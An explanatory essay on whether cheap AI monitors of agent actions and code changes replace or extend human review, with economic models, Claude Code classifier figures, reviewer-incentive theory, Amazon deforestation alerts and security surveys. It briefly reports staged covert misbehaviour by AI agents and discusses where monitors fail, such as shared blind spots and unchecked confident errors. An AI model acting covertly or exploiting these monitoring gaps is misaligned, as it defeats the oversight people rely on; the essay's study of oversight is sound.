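# Does cheap AI monitoring replace human overseers or extend oversight to what nobody checked?

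## What is being compared: no review, nominal review and careful review

AI models now do checking work that used to need a person. They read proposed software changes, sort security alerts, and review what other AI systems are about to do, for a small fraction of a human reviewer's price. Some people expect this to replace human reviewers, while others expect it to extend review to work that nobody was checking.

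Suppose nobody at a ten-person firm monitors its systems or reads changes to its software and settings before they go live. The firm buys an automated monitor that catches 40% of harmful changes, where previously it caught none. At a large firm, reviewers read every change and catch 90% of the harmful ones. If that firm buys the same monitor and moves its reviewers to other work, its catch rate falls to 40%. The monitor improves oversight at the first firm and weakens it at the second because only the second had careful reviewers to replace.

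A monitor is an automated system, now usually an AI model, that checks actions or outputs and flags or blocks the suspicious ones. Much of what monitors check comes from AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and using tools. An agent fixing a bug will search the files, edit some of them, run the tests and try again, and somebody could check each of those steps. The agent often submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change to a body of code, for review before it is merged. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, describe the usual process on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software. A person or an automated account submits the pull request, review may take several rounds with human reviewers, an AI reviewer or both, and a human maintainer makes the final decision.

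### Coverage and detection

Coverage is the share of actions, code changes or firms that receive any check. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a reviewer or monitor catches among those it checks. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a monitor flags.

Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions in a week and 100 of them are harmful. One engineer reads 100 actions picked at random, so coverage is 1%. The sample contains one harmful action on average, and the engineer has a detection rate of 90%, so the engineer catches about 0.9 harmful actions a week. A monitor with a detection rate of 40% reads all 10,000 actions and catches 40 harmful ones. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless actions. Someone then has to review 139 flags, which is not much more than the 100 actions the engineer was reading before. When harm is much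 rarer than this, false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

So overall protection, meaning the share of all harmful items that get caught, is roughly

protection ≈ coverage × detection rate.

For the engineer that is 1% × 90% = 0.9%, and for the monitor 100% × 40% = 40%. Even a monitor with a detection rate of 1% would do slightly better than the engineer if it read everything.

The rough calculation above assumes that the checked items are no riskier than the rest, but good reviewers do not sample at random. If the engineer read the 100 actions that touched passwords and payments, and half of all the harmful actions were among them, protection would be 50% × 90% = 45%, slightly better than the monitor. Reviewing only well-chosen cases can also catch more than skimming everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending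 people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The experiment staged covert misbehaviour by AI agents, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work.

Catching a harmful action is also different from preventing the harm. A blocking check judges an action before it runs and can stop it. One example is "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier judges each command or tool use. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

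Offline monitoring reviews the record of an agent's actions after the agent has carried them out. The review doesn't have to be fast, and it can detect a series of steps that each looked harmless but together caused harm. It can't restore a deleted database, so a 40% detection rate is more useful before the action when the harm is instant and permanent. When the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to step in, the same rate is about as useful before or after. A false alarm offline only takes up a reader's time, while a false alarm from a blocking check halts legitimate work.

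### The three starting points

The simplest comparison is with no review, where anything the monitor catches is a gain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review on 61% of them. The share that nobody read is probably lower, because some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a record.

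Nominal review is human review that takes place formally but catches little. One way to arrive there is plain arithmetic. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, lets V be the number of outputs needing review in a period, L the reviewer time that each needs, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a week and has 50 hours to review them, just enough to spend the half hour each one needs. If AI tools triple the volume, the team needs 150 hours but still has 50. It must then either skip two-thirds of the pull requests or spend only ten minutes on each.

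Suppose a team reviews V outputs a week, a share p of the outputs contain an error, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors. The team then catches Vpd errors a week and misses Vp(1 − d). If V is 100, p is 5% and d is 80%, it catches four errors and misses one. If V rises to 300 and the rush cuts d to 40%, it catches six and misses nine. Anyone judging the reviewers by the number of errors they report would think review had improved.

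Naito has patent offices, courts and journals in mind, and treats the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Some evidence supports it. When promotions leave patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

Monotony also makes review nominal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are asked to permit every command keep clicking "approve" but stop paying attention to what they are approving. Many then let the agent act without prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example,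 a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside that script run.

Careful review needs a reviewer with the time and knowledge to find the fault and the authority to refuse the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) notes that guidelines from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require human review of every pull request. Such a rule ensures that someone reviews each change, but not that they find its faults, and records of who reviewed what are a poor guide to whether they did. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) tried and failed to replicate an earlier finding that participation in review influenced later defects. Adding review measures to a statistical model barely changed how well it explained the defects,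 whereas past defects, module size and the number of authors all mattered. Reviewers do find bugs, so this result is hardly a case against reviewing, but it is a reason to test reviewers before calling their work careful. Similarly, *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in companies, treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or else to state openly as an assumption.

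Use of a single product, Claude Code, can involve no review, nominal review or careful review. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. When the checks are on, users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which looks much more like careful review. We can't tell from the 3% rate alone whether users read the prompts, because nearly all the commands may have been fine. When experimenters swapped a plainly dangerous command into the prompts, paid testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate is very low, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result and the fact that the testers were not working on their own projects.

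The table below shows the arithmetic for a hypothetical monitor with full coverage and a detection rate of 40%. Any human reviewers also check everything.

| Starting point | Human detection rate | Protection before | Monitor added, humans stay | Monitor in place of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | none | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Nominal review | 10% | 10% | 46% | 40% |
| Careful review | 90% | 90% | 94% | 40% |

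Replacing the human reviewers does serious damage only in the bottom row. In the middle row, the detection rate is six points lower than if the firm had kept them, but the firm is still far better protected than before. With a better monitor, one that has a detection rate of 89%, replacing even the careful reviewers would lower the firm's rate by one point.

The fourth column is optimistic because it assumes that the humans and the monitor miss things independently, so that careful reviewers and the monitor together miss 10% × 60% = 6%. Reviewers may instead rely on the monitor, or miss the same hard cases. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a weak monitor to careful review could therefore leave a firm catching less than the 90% that careful reviewers catch alone, even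 if nobody loses a job.

### What would have happened otherwise

Expansion is automated checking of items that nobody would otherwise have checked. Substitution is automated checking that replaces a check a human would otherwise have made. Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the automated check, which logs do not record.

Suppose a company handles 1,000 pull requests a month and people review 600 of them. It installs a monitor on all 1,000, and a year later people review 500. If they would have kept reviewing 600 without the monitor, it extended oversight to 400 pull requests (expansion) and replaced human review on 100 (substitution). If they were overloaded and would have dropped to 450 without it, the monitor replaced no human review and people review 50 more than they otherwise would have, but the company's records would look the same as in the first case.

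The baseline can also change over time, whether or not a monitor is added. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at code repositories that receive pull requests from AI agents. In May 2025, 34% of them merged every such pull request without review, and by February 2026 only 13% did. A monitor installed in one of those 34% in May would have counted entirely as extending oversight to unchecked code. By winter, people might well have been reading the code in some of those repositories even without the monitor.

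The ten-person firm is also a less clear case of no review than it looked. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that only 30% of businesses monitor their users' activity, which is consistent with such a firm being unwatched. But 44% of micro businesses, the smallest class, have an outside security provider, up from 39% a year earlier. For some small firms, AI monitoring should therefore be compared with a contractor's work rather than with no review.

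A monitor can create some of the work it checks. Xu and colleagues found that submissions rose sharply at first when projects adopted an AI reviewer. Checking a pull request that exists only because of the AI reviewer does not usefully count as expansion or substitution.

Nominal review also makes the definitions hard to apply. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests used to get substantive review comments, and that 54% did once AI agents reviewed nearly all of them. A human still approves each one, so the AI reviewer neither extended nor replaced oversight if we count approvals, but it extended oversight to many changes that had only been skimmed if we count substantive comments.

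### Share, number and headcount

People who argue about whether AI is replacing reviewers often cite different measures: the share of items that humans review, the number they review, and the number of reviewers employed. One of these can rise while another falls at the same firm.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over roughly the same period. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number without one rose from 11 to about 99. The number of developers acting as reviewers also grew, by half.

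He and colleagues conclude that automated review, which rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests, replaced some human review as well as adding to it. That is a fair reading of the share of pull requests that humans reviewed, but whether it holds for the number of human reviews depends on what the company would have done without AI reviewers. Keeping human review at the old 89% would have required about 276 human reviews for every 89 done before. The company might instead have merged less code, or merged more code that nobody had checked.

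None of these counts measures how closely anyone read. At the same company, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose and human review comments per line of code fell. Less careful reading would show up in the detection rate, if it shows up anywhere.

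Headcount needs separate treatment because code review is seldom a job in itself. The company's larger reviewer pool consisted of developers who also wrote code, so its growth is weak evidence about employment. A security team whose analysts read alerts all day is much more exposed to job cuts. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies track how many researchers they employ, how much time those researchers spend on oversight, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. They also distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company achieves. A cheap monitor adds capacity, which a company can use to check more, employ fewer people, or produce more work that needs checking.

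## What economic theory predicts when checking becomes cheap

How a firm uses a cheap monitor should depend largely on how much it could lose from each action. The model below illustrates this with invented prices and detection rates.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful and L the loss if it is, so the expected loss is pL. A reviewer with detection rate d prevents a share d of that loss on average. If the reviewer costs c per action, the check is worth making when

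d × pL > c.

Suppose a human review costs $5 and catches 90% of harmful actions, while a review by an AI monitor costs one cent and catches 60%. Suppose also that their misses are independent and that catching a harmful action prevents the whole loss.

With these numbers, human review is worth its cost when the expected loss exceeds $5 / 0.9 = $5.56, and the monitor is worth its cost above $0.01 / 0.6 = $0.017. If the monitor is already running, adding a human catches only another 36% of harmful actions (90% of the 40% the monitor misses), so human review is then worthwhile only above $5 / 0.36 = $13.89.

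| Expected loss per action | Before the monitor | With the monitor | Change in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.017 | No check | No check | None |
| $0.017 to $5.56 | No check | Monitor only | 0% to 60% (expansion) |
| $5.56 to $13.89 | Human only | Monitor only | 90% to 60% (substitution) |
| Above $13.89 | Human only | Both | 90% to 96% |

In the substitution band, the firm accepts worse detection because it saves money. For example, if an action has an expected loss of $10 if unchecked, human review might cost $5 and reduce that loss to $1, for a total of $6. The monitor might cost a cent and reduce the loss to $4, for a total of $4.01. Switching from human review to the monitor would then save the firm about $2 per action but quadruple the expected harm.

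In this model, a cheaper monitor extends oversight to more actions, and people are replaced mostly when the monitor gets better. If the price falls tenfold, the monitor becomes worth running on actions with an expected loss of only $0.0017, but the thresholds for using human reviewers don't change. If the detection rate rises from 60% to 90% instead, the firm stops using human reviewers for actions with an expected loss below $55.56. Replacement also does less damage as quality rises, since a monitor with a 90% detection rate is as good as the human it replaces.

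Whether the monitor mainly extends or mainly replaces oversight depends on how many of a firm's actions fall in each band. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a week. Of these, 2,000 are too trivial to check, 7,700 have an average expected loss of 50 cents, 200 average $10 and 100 average $50. The monitor gives 7,700 actions their first check and replaces a human on 200, so most of the change is expansion when counted by actions, though the reviewers would call it replacement because human reviews fall from 300 a week to 100. Expected harm falls from $3,850 to $1,540 on the 50-cent actions, rises from $200 to $800 on the $10 actions, and falls from $500 to $200 on the $50 actions. The total falls from $4,550 to $2,540. If another firm's agents only issued refunds with an expected loss of $10 each, the monitor would replace human review on all of them and expected harm would quadruple.

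### False alarms and shared misses

The calculation so far has assumed that the monitor raises no false alarms. Suppose instead that it flags 1% of harmless actions and a person spends $5 of working time on each flag. That adds about five cents to the cost of every action, five times the price of the monitor. Monitoring then pays only when the expected loss per action exceeds 10 cents, up from 1.7 cents. If each false alarm also halts work and costs the firm $50 in total, the threshold rises to about 85 cents. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on cheap machine evaluation, makes the more general argument that what matters is the total cost of a usable check within a workflow, of which the price of running the model is only part.

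Flags also create human work where there was none. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are harmful, each harmful action costs the firm $100, and a human review costs $5. The expected loss is only $1 per action, so the firm reviews none of them. The monitor then flags 60 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones. Because more than a third of the flagged actions are harmful, the expected loss on each is about $38, and the firm now reviews all 159.

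The upper threshold rises if the monitor and the human miss the same things. In the worst case, the monitor misses everything the human misses, so it adds nothing to a human who reads every action. The firm then has to choose one or the other, and the human becomes the better choice above $16.63 instead of $13.89, which is a modest change. It would be worse if reviewers relied on the monitor. If that reduced the human's detection rate from 90% to 50%, the two together would catch only 80%. The firm could avoid this by hiding the monitor's verdict until the human has decided. Measuring the size of either effect requires experiments.

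### When cheaper checking leads to more actions

The bands assume a fixed number of actions, but a firm runs an action only if it is worth more than the cost of checking it plus any remaining expected loss. Without the monitor, an action with an expected loss of $5 goes unchecked and has to be worth more than $5. With the monitor, that threshold falls to $2.01, so the firm will run many actions it would previously have turned down. For an action with an expected loss of $20, the threshold falls from $7 to $5.81. Actions of this kind are in the top band, where both the monitor and a human check them, so each extra one adds a human review.

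The number of human reviews can therefore rise even as the share of actions that humans review falls. If that share falls from 30% to 10%, the number of reviews rises only if the total number of actions more than triples. The number of reviews did rise at the software company that He and colleagues followed, but cheaper checking can't explain all of the increase, because the company had told its engineers to double their output.

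Making a resource cheaper or more efficient to use can increase total consumption of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives the condition under which a price cut raises total spending on AI models. Because spending is price times quantity, the quantity must grow by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price of a check drops by 90%, a firm has to run more than ten times as many checks before its bill goes up. This condition applies only to the monitoring bill, and the number of human reviews could rise or fall.

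*Judgement in the Age of Jev* proposes a version of the paradox for checking. Firms might start checking intermediate steps as well as final outputs, check continuously instead of periodically, or use several evaluators instead of one. The paper treats this as a hypothesis and lists reasons it might fail. A firm may have few unchecked items that it would want checked, which in the model above means few actions between 1.7 cents and $5.56. Extra checks may be worth little, people may not trust the evaluator, or the law may require a human. The volume effect also requires checking to be a large part of an action's cost, since a $5 review will not determine whether a firm runs an action that earns it $500.

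### What agents can do and what people can verify

The model also assumes that a human check costs $5 whatever the task. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, assume instead that tasks differ enormously in how hard they are to check, and that computing power by itself does little to reduce that difficulty. In the simple form of their theory,

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S.

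Here i is how hard the task is to automate and K is the available computing power and knowledge. For verification, w is an expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that an investment was bad, and the expert who approved it is responsible for it during that time.

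A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result when verifying it costs less than the firm's verification budget. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Suppose agents are cheaper than people on 40 tasks out of 100, and people can afford to verify 30 of those 40. More computing power then makes agents cheaper on 90 tasks, while people can afford to verify at most 50. Even if they verify all 50, the number of unverified tasks rises from 10 to 40, and the verified share of agents' work falls from 75% to 56%.

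A firm might deploy agents on those 40 tasks anyway, because it does not have to bear the full cost of failure. In the theory, it chooses the verification budget that minimises its spending on verification plus what it expects to pay for unverified mistakes. If courts, insurers and customers make it pay for very little, the best budget is close to the minimum. But Catalini and colleagues also find that a firm spends more on verification as it deploys more agents, because it has more at stake.

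The same reasoning applies to the bands. If a firm pays for only a fifth of the harm its agents do, it brings in human reviewers only when an action's total expected harm passes $27.78, rather than the $5.56 that would apply if it paid for all of it. The one-cent monitor is worth running once that harm passes about eight cents. A cheap monitor does the most good under weak liability because it covers a wide range of actions that should have had a human reviewer but never did.

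*Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves little room for this, partly because it treats a task as either verifiable or not, with no place for a check that catches 60% of errors. It also reclassifies a check as execution, which machines can do, once the check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes its tests. "Verification" then covers, by definition, only the part that needs scarce human judgement. The prediction that verification stays scarce is therefore weaker than it looks for things like agent commands, where much of the checking may turn out to be measurable.

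Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI. The checker and the agent may have similar training and so share blind spots. If so, the fraction of work that appears verified rises while the agents drift further from what people wanted. They model this by multiplying the rate of drift by a penalty much greater than one, whose size they assume rather than measure.

The warning still holds where a firm misjudges how good its monitor is. Suppose the monitor shares so many blind spots with the agent that it catches 20% of harmful actions, but the firm believes it catches 60%. For actions that nobody was checking, a 20% monitor that costs one cent per check is still worth using when the expected loss exceeds five cents. But the firm also stops human review for expected losses up to $13.89, when it should stop only up to $6.94. For an action with an expected loss of $10, the firm expects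 checking and remaining losses to total $4.01, but they actually total $8.01, compared with $6 under human review alone. The firm may also run more actions because they look safer than they are, so even extending checks to actions nobody was checking can do harm if the firm's estimate of the monitor is badly wrong.

Their other worry is that if agents take over routine tasks, fewer people will gain the experience needed to verify work, because people gain it by doing the work themselves. In the formula above, halving experience doubles the cost of verification if wages stay the same. At $10 a review, the firm in the example would use both the monitor and a human only for actions above $27.78. If reviewers learn on the $10 actions, replacing them there could make the $50 actions more expensive to review a few years later. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among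 workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with there being fewer beginners, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking. They also acknowledge that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers also choose how carefully to check, so the share of errors they catch depends on what they gain from checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that a more reliable AI makes careful human oversight more expensive, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that when errors are rare, people have to put effort into reading outputs that are nearly always correct. A firm may then rationally delay adopting the better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system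 because it keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. An AI produces an output that is wrong with probability p. A human reviewer chooses an effort level e and corrects a share q(e) of the errors, so the final output is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

The employer can't see the reviewer's effort, only whether the output was right, and pays R for each correct output. Checking harder can raise the reviewer's pay only when the AI was wrong, which happens with a small probability p. If q(e) is the chance of catching an error at effort e, the reviewer adds effort until the expected pay from a little more, R × p × q′(e), equals its cost. If p halves, R has to double to get the same effort.

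For example, suppose a reviewer who exerts effort e corrects a share e of the errors, at a personal cost of e²/2 dollars. An employer who wants half the errors corrected has to pay $5 per correct output when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and $500 at 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents in each case.

Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem, including bonuses for overall accuracy and random spot checks. But the general result is milder than the simple one. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, pay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, that lower limit triples, while 1/p grows a hundredfold.

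The proof also assumes that pay for a task can't go below zero. A $50 charge for each wrong output would give the reviewer the same incentive as a $50 bonus for each right one. But at a 1% error rate the expected charge would be only 25 cents per task, which a slightly higher base wage would cover. Employers can rarely fine people, though the threat of losing a job or a licence works in a similar way. Some reviewers also care about doing the job well, but according to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the payment model.

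The problem gets worse when humans review what a monitor let through. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful actions leaves about 40% for the human to find, so the simple bonus has to be two and a half times as large. If the $5 price of human review were all bonus, it would rise to $12.50, and the firm would stop using humans on everything below $34.72. The humans would be as capable of finding faults as before, but keeping them alert would cost more than the firm was willing to pay.

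One remedy, proposed by Yin and colleagues, is for the employer to plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for catching them. With the same effort costs as before, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying $10 for each catch leads the reviewer to correct half of all errors. This costs the employer an average of 25 cents per task, however reliable the AI becomes. Planted errors also let the firm measure its reviewers' detection rate, and planting them in the work the monitor checks would expose the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues worry about. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognize them and skim everything else.

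Reviewers may stop looking even when nobody has designed a bad contract. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel", according to a summary by Harvard's D3. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who weighs the benefit of getting a task right against the effort of checking the AI's output. If we put the paper's example values into its formula, a worker of middling speed and fairly good checking ability detects about 58% of errors when the AI is right 65% of the time. The worker detects about 21% when the AI is right 90% of the time, and stops checking when its accuracy exceeds roughly 94%. Yet final results improve throughout, from about 80% success for the worker and the 65% AI together to roughly 94% or more once the AI goes unchecked.

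So a fall in vigilance is harmful only when the remaining errors hurt the institution much more than the worker, as a rare deletion of a customer database might. Huang and colleagues also find that workers switch abruptly between doing a task by hand and delegating it, because a small change in ability can change which they prefer. A firm could therefore suddenly lose a good deal of careful work after a minor improvement in its AI.

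Sending people only the doubtful cases avoids much of this. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave humans the uncertain ones. Showing humans the AI's prediction as well added almost nothing. With a monitor, people would read flagged actions, over a third of which were harmful in the earlier example, instead of a long queue of approved ones. But nobody would then check the cases the monitor confidently got wrong, so planted errors or a small random sample would be needed to detect such mistakes.

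### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

All of this assumes that somebody can act on what a monitor finds. One of the better studies of that step comes from Brazil, where most clearing of the Amazon forest is illegal and the area is far too large to patrol. In 2004 the government introduced DETER, which compares satellite images over time and issues an alert where forest has disappeared. Officers from Ibama, the environmental enforcement agency, use the alerts to decide where to go. Before DETER, they relied on their own intelligence gathering and a telephone hotline.

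Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, estimated the effect of this enforcement on deforestation. Officers go where people are clearing forest, so places with many officers also tend to have a lot of deforestation, and simply comparing them with other places would mislead. The study therefore uses differences in cloud cover. DETER can't see through clouds, so a cloudy year brings fewer alerts and fewer officers to a district for reasons that have little to do with the amount of clearing there. The comparison also adjusts for rainfall and temperature, which could affect both clouds and clearing.

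The data cover 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and use fines for deforestation as a proxy for the presence of officers. When cloud cover was ten percentage points higher, officers issued 5.6% fewer fines. Increasing monitoring and enforcement by 50% reduced deforestation the following year by an estimated 25%. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is much less certain because the standard error is nearly half the estimate. The true effect could be very small or almost twice as large.

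Assunção and colleagues then simulated two alternatives. The Amazon lost 69,500 square kilometres of forest from 2007 to 2016. It would have lost 338,000 with no enforcement and 279,000 with enforcement at its level before DETER. They take the second figure as evidence that accurate targeting mattered as well as greater effort. But the simulation changes only the number of fines, so it can't separate the effect of better targeting from that of more officers.

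The study also doesn't test what an alert does on its own. Its use of clouds assumes that they affect deforestation only through enforcement, which rules out any effect from an alert that nobody acts on. There is reason to believe this assumption because of how enforcement works. If officers arrive while the clearing is under way, they can seize or destroy the tractors, a heavy and immediate loss. If they arrive afterwards, the machines have usually gone, and authorities in the Amazon collect few of the fines they issue. An alert is valuable because it gets officers there in time to use their strongest power. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025), in *DETERring more than Deforestation*, used the same cloud method and found that the enforcement also reduced homicides. Deforestation alerts are unlikely to do that except by bringing officials to the area.

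In Brazil, then, automated monitoring covered land that nobody had been watching and made each officer more useful, but officers were still needed. Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) estimated that halving the monitoring and enforcement budget, as the government had proposed for 2020, could increase deforestation by 45%.

The same limit applies to a firm that buys a monitor for its computer systems. If the monitor detects 60% of attacks and somebody acts in time on a third of its alerts, it prevents 20% of the loss. A check that blocks actions automatically can do better because it doesn't rely on someone responding to an alert. But when a person has to shut down an account or restore a system, a ten-person firm with nobody on call at night will get much less from the same alerts than a large company with a security team.

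## Surveys: which firms have security monitoring, by size

Nearly all businesses are small, so how far cheap monitors can extend oversight depends largely on what monitoring small firms already have. The best evidence is the UK government's yearly cyber security survey. For the 2025/2026 edition, the pollster Ipsos sampled businesses at random and surveyed 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. According to the survey's technical report, other surveys often cover only larger organisations with IT professionals, or collect answers only online, and so miss the typical firm. The UK survey excludes sole traders and businesses with no online presence. A result near 30% has a margin of error of ±2.4 percentage points.

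In the past year, 32% of businesses had used tools designed for security monitoring, such as software that looks for intruders on a network. The share that monitored what users do was 33% in the detailed results but 30% in the summary. In all, 48% did at least one of the two, so about 17% did both and 52% did neither. The government's estimates imply that there are about 1.4 million businesses, so roughly 740,000 had neither kind of monitoring.

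| Share of UK businesses with | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one step to identify cyber risks | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Monitoring tools or user monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| A formal plan for responding to incidents | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| An external cyber security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| Some AI tools in use | 21% | 39% | 45% |

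Firms with fewer than 50 staff make up 97% of businesses, so the first column mostly describes them. We can estimate from the other two columns that about 47% of these smaller firms have some monitoring, roughly half the rate of large companies. The gap is wider for response plans, which only 21% of micro businesses (fewer than ten staff) have.

Counting firms overstates how much activity goes unmonitored, because a large company counts the same as a village shop but has many more machines and records.

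### Having a tool and using it

A firm that answers "yes" to the monitoring question may have the tool on only three of its ten laptops. The tool may be switched off, or send its alerts to an inbox that nobody opens. The answer also doesn't show what share of attacks the tool detects. So the 32% is closer to an upper limit on the share of firms with working monitoring than to an estimate of that share.

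Some firms that have monitoring will also say they don't. Some products sold as antivirus software also watch for suspicious behaviour, and 81% of UK businesses have up-to-date malware protection, so an owner could have a monitor without calling it one. A contractor might also be monitoring the firm's systems without the owner knowing much about it. Ipsos spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security at each business, yet 22% didn't know whether the business had insurance against cyber attacks. Some of them probably knew no more about their monitoring software.

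The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026), produced with CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, gives some idea of the gap between having a tool and using it. It covers 1,000 business leaders in ten industries, at firms with two to a thousand staff. According to SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026), 87% had introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, but only 51% required it on all key business accounts. Similarly, 88% had backups but only 61% had tested them. In both cases, about a third or more of the firms with the safeguard were not using it fully. If monitoring tools followed the same pattern, the UK's 32% would shrink to around 20% in full use. The real shortfall could easily be larger, because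 alerts need daily attention.

The percentages in the American survey are harder to rely on. In that survey, 87% of firms used AI, compared with 21% in the UK survey, and the share with multi-factor authentication was nearly twice the UK's 47%. Differences between the countries and in question wording may explain part of this, but the American sample probably also contains larger and more digital firms than a random sample would. The comparison between owning a safeguard and using it is more trustworthy than either percentage alone, because both are measured in the same firms.

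Surveys by security companies deserve even less weight, because those companies sell fixes for the problems they report. CIO Influence reports a survey by the vendor VikingCloud in which 84% of small-business owners said they managed their own security. This is consistent with small firms lacking specialists, but an owner who hires a contractor and pays the bills might also claim to manage security.

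Reported breach rates are a poor test of whether monitoring works. In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses and 42% of micro businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. Large firms are more attractive targets, but they also have more equipment to detect attacks, and the government suggests that poorer detection may partly explain small firms' lower rate. A firm that installs a good monitor could therefore report more breaches the following year while suffering fewer. The American survey's breach figures are also hard to interpret. Firms that had suffered a breach were more likely to have a response plan that they followed, 75% against 52%, most likely because many wrote the plan afterwards.

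### Little sign of growth

If cheaper tools were already spreading monitoring to small firms, the share of firms that have it should be rising. In the UK, 52% of businesses took some step to identify cyber risks, up from 49% a year earlier, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The government tracks ten areas of security practice and lists significant rises over the year in three of them, none of which is monitoring. For basic protections such as firewalls, access controls and prompt software updates, 24% of businesses had controls in all five areas covered by the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, compared with 29% in 2020/2021.

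Spain has better figures by firm size. Its statistics office, INE, asks firms whether they have a system for detecting suspicious activity, as part of a survey that all EU countries run. The EU definition, as listed by the statistics database AllThatStats, also requires the system to raise alerts and excludes standalone antivirus software. INE's percentages are based only on firms with at least one security measure, so the table below converts them into shares of all firms. It covers two survey rounds that appear to date from 2022 and 2024.

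| Spanish firms with a monitoring system | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 10% | 9% |
| 10 to 49 staff | 30% | 31% |
| 50 to 249 staff | 57% | 54% |
| 250 or more staff | 78% | 81% |

INE reports the smallest firms in separate tables, and its later figure for them is slightly lower than its earlier one. None of the changes is large. A Spanish firm with more than 250 staff is about nine times as likely to have a monitoring system as one with fewer than ten, and the gap did not narrow between the two rounds.

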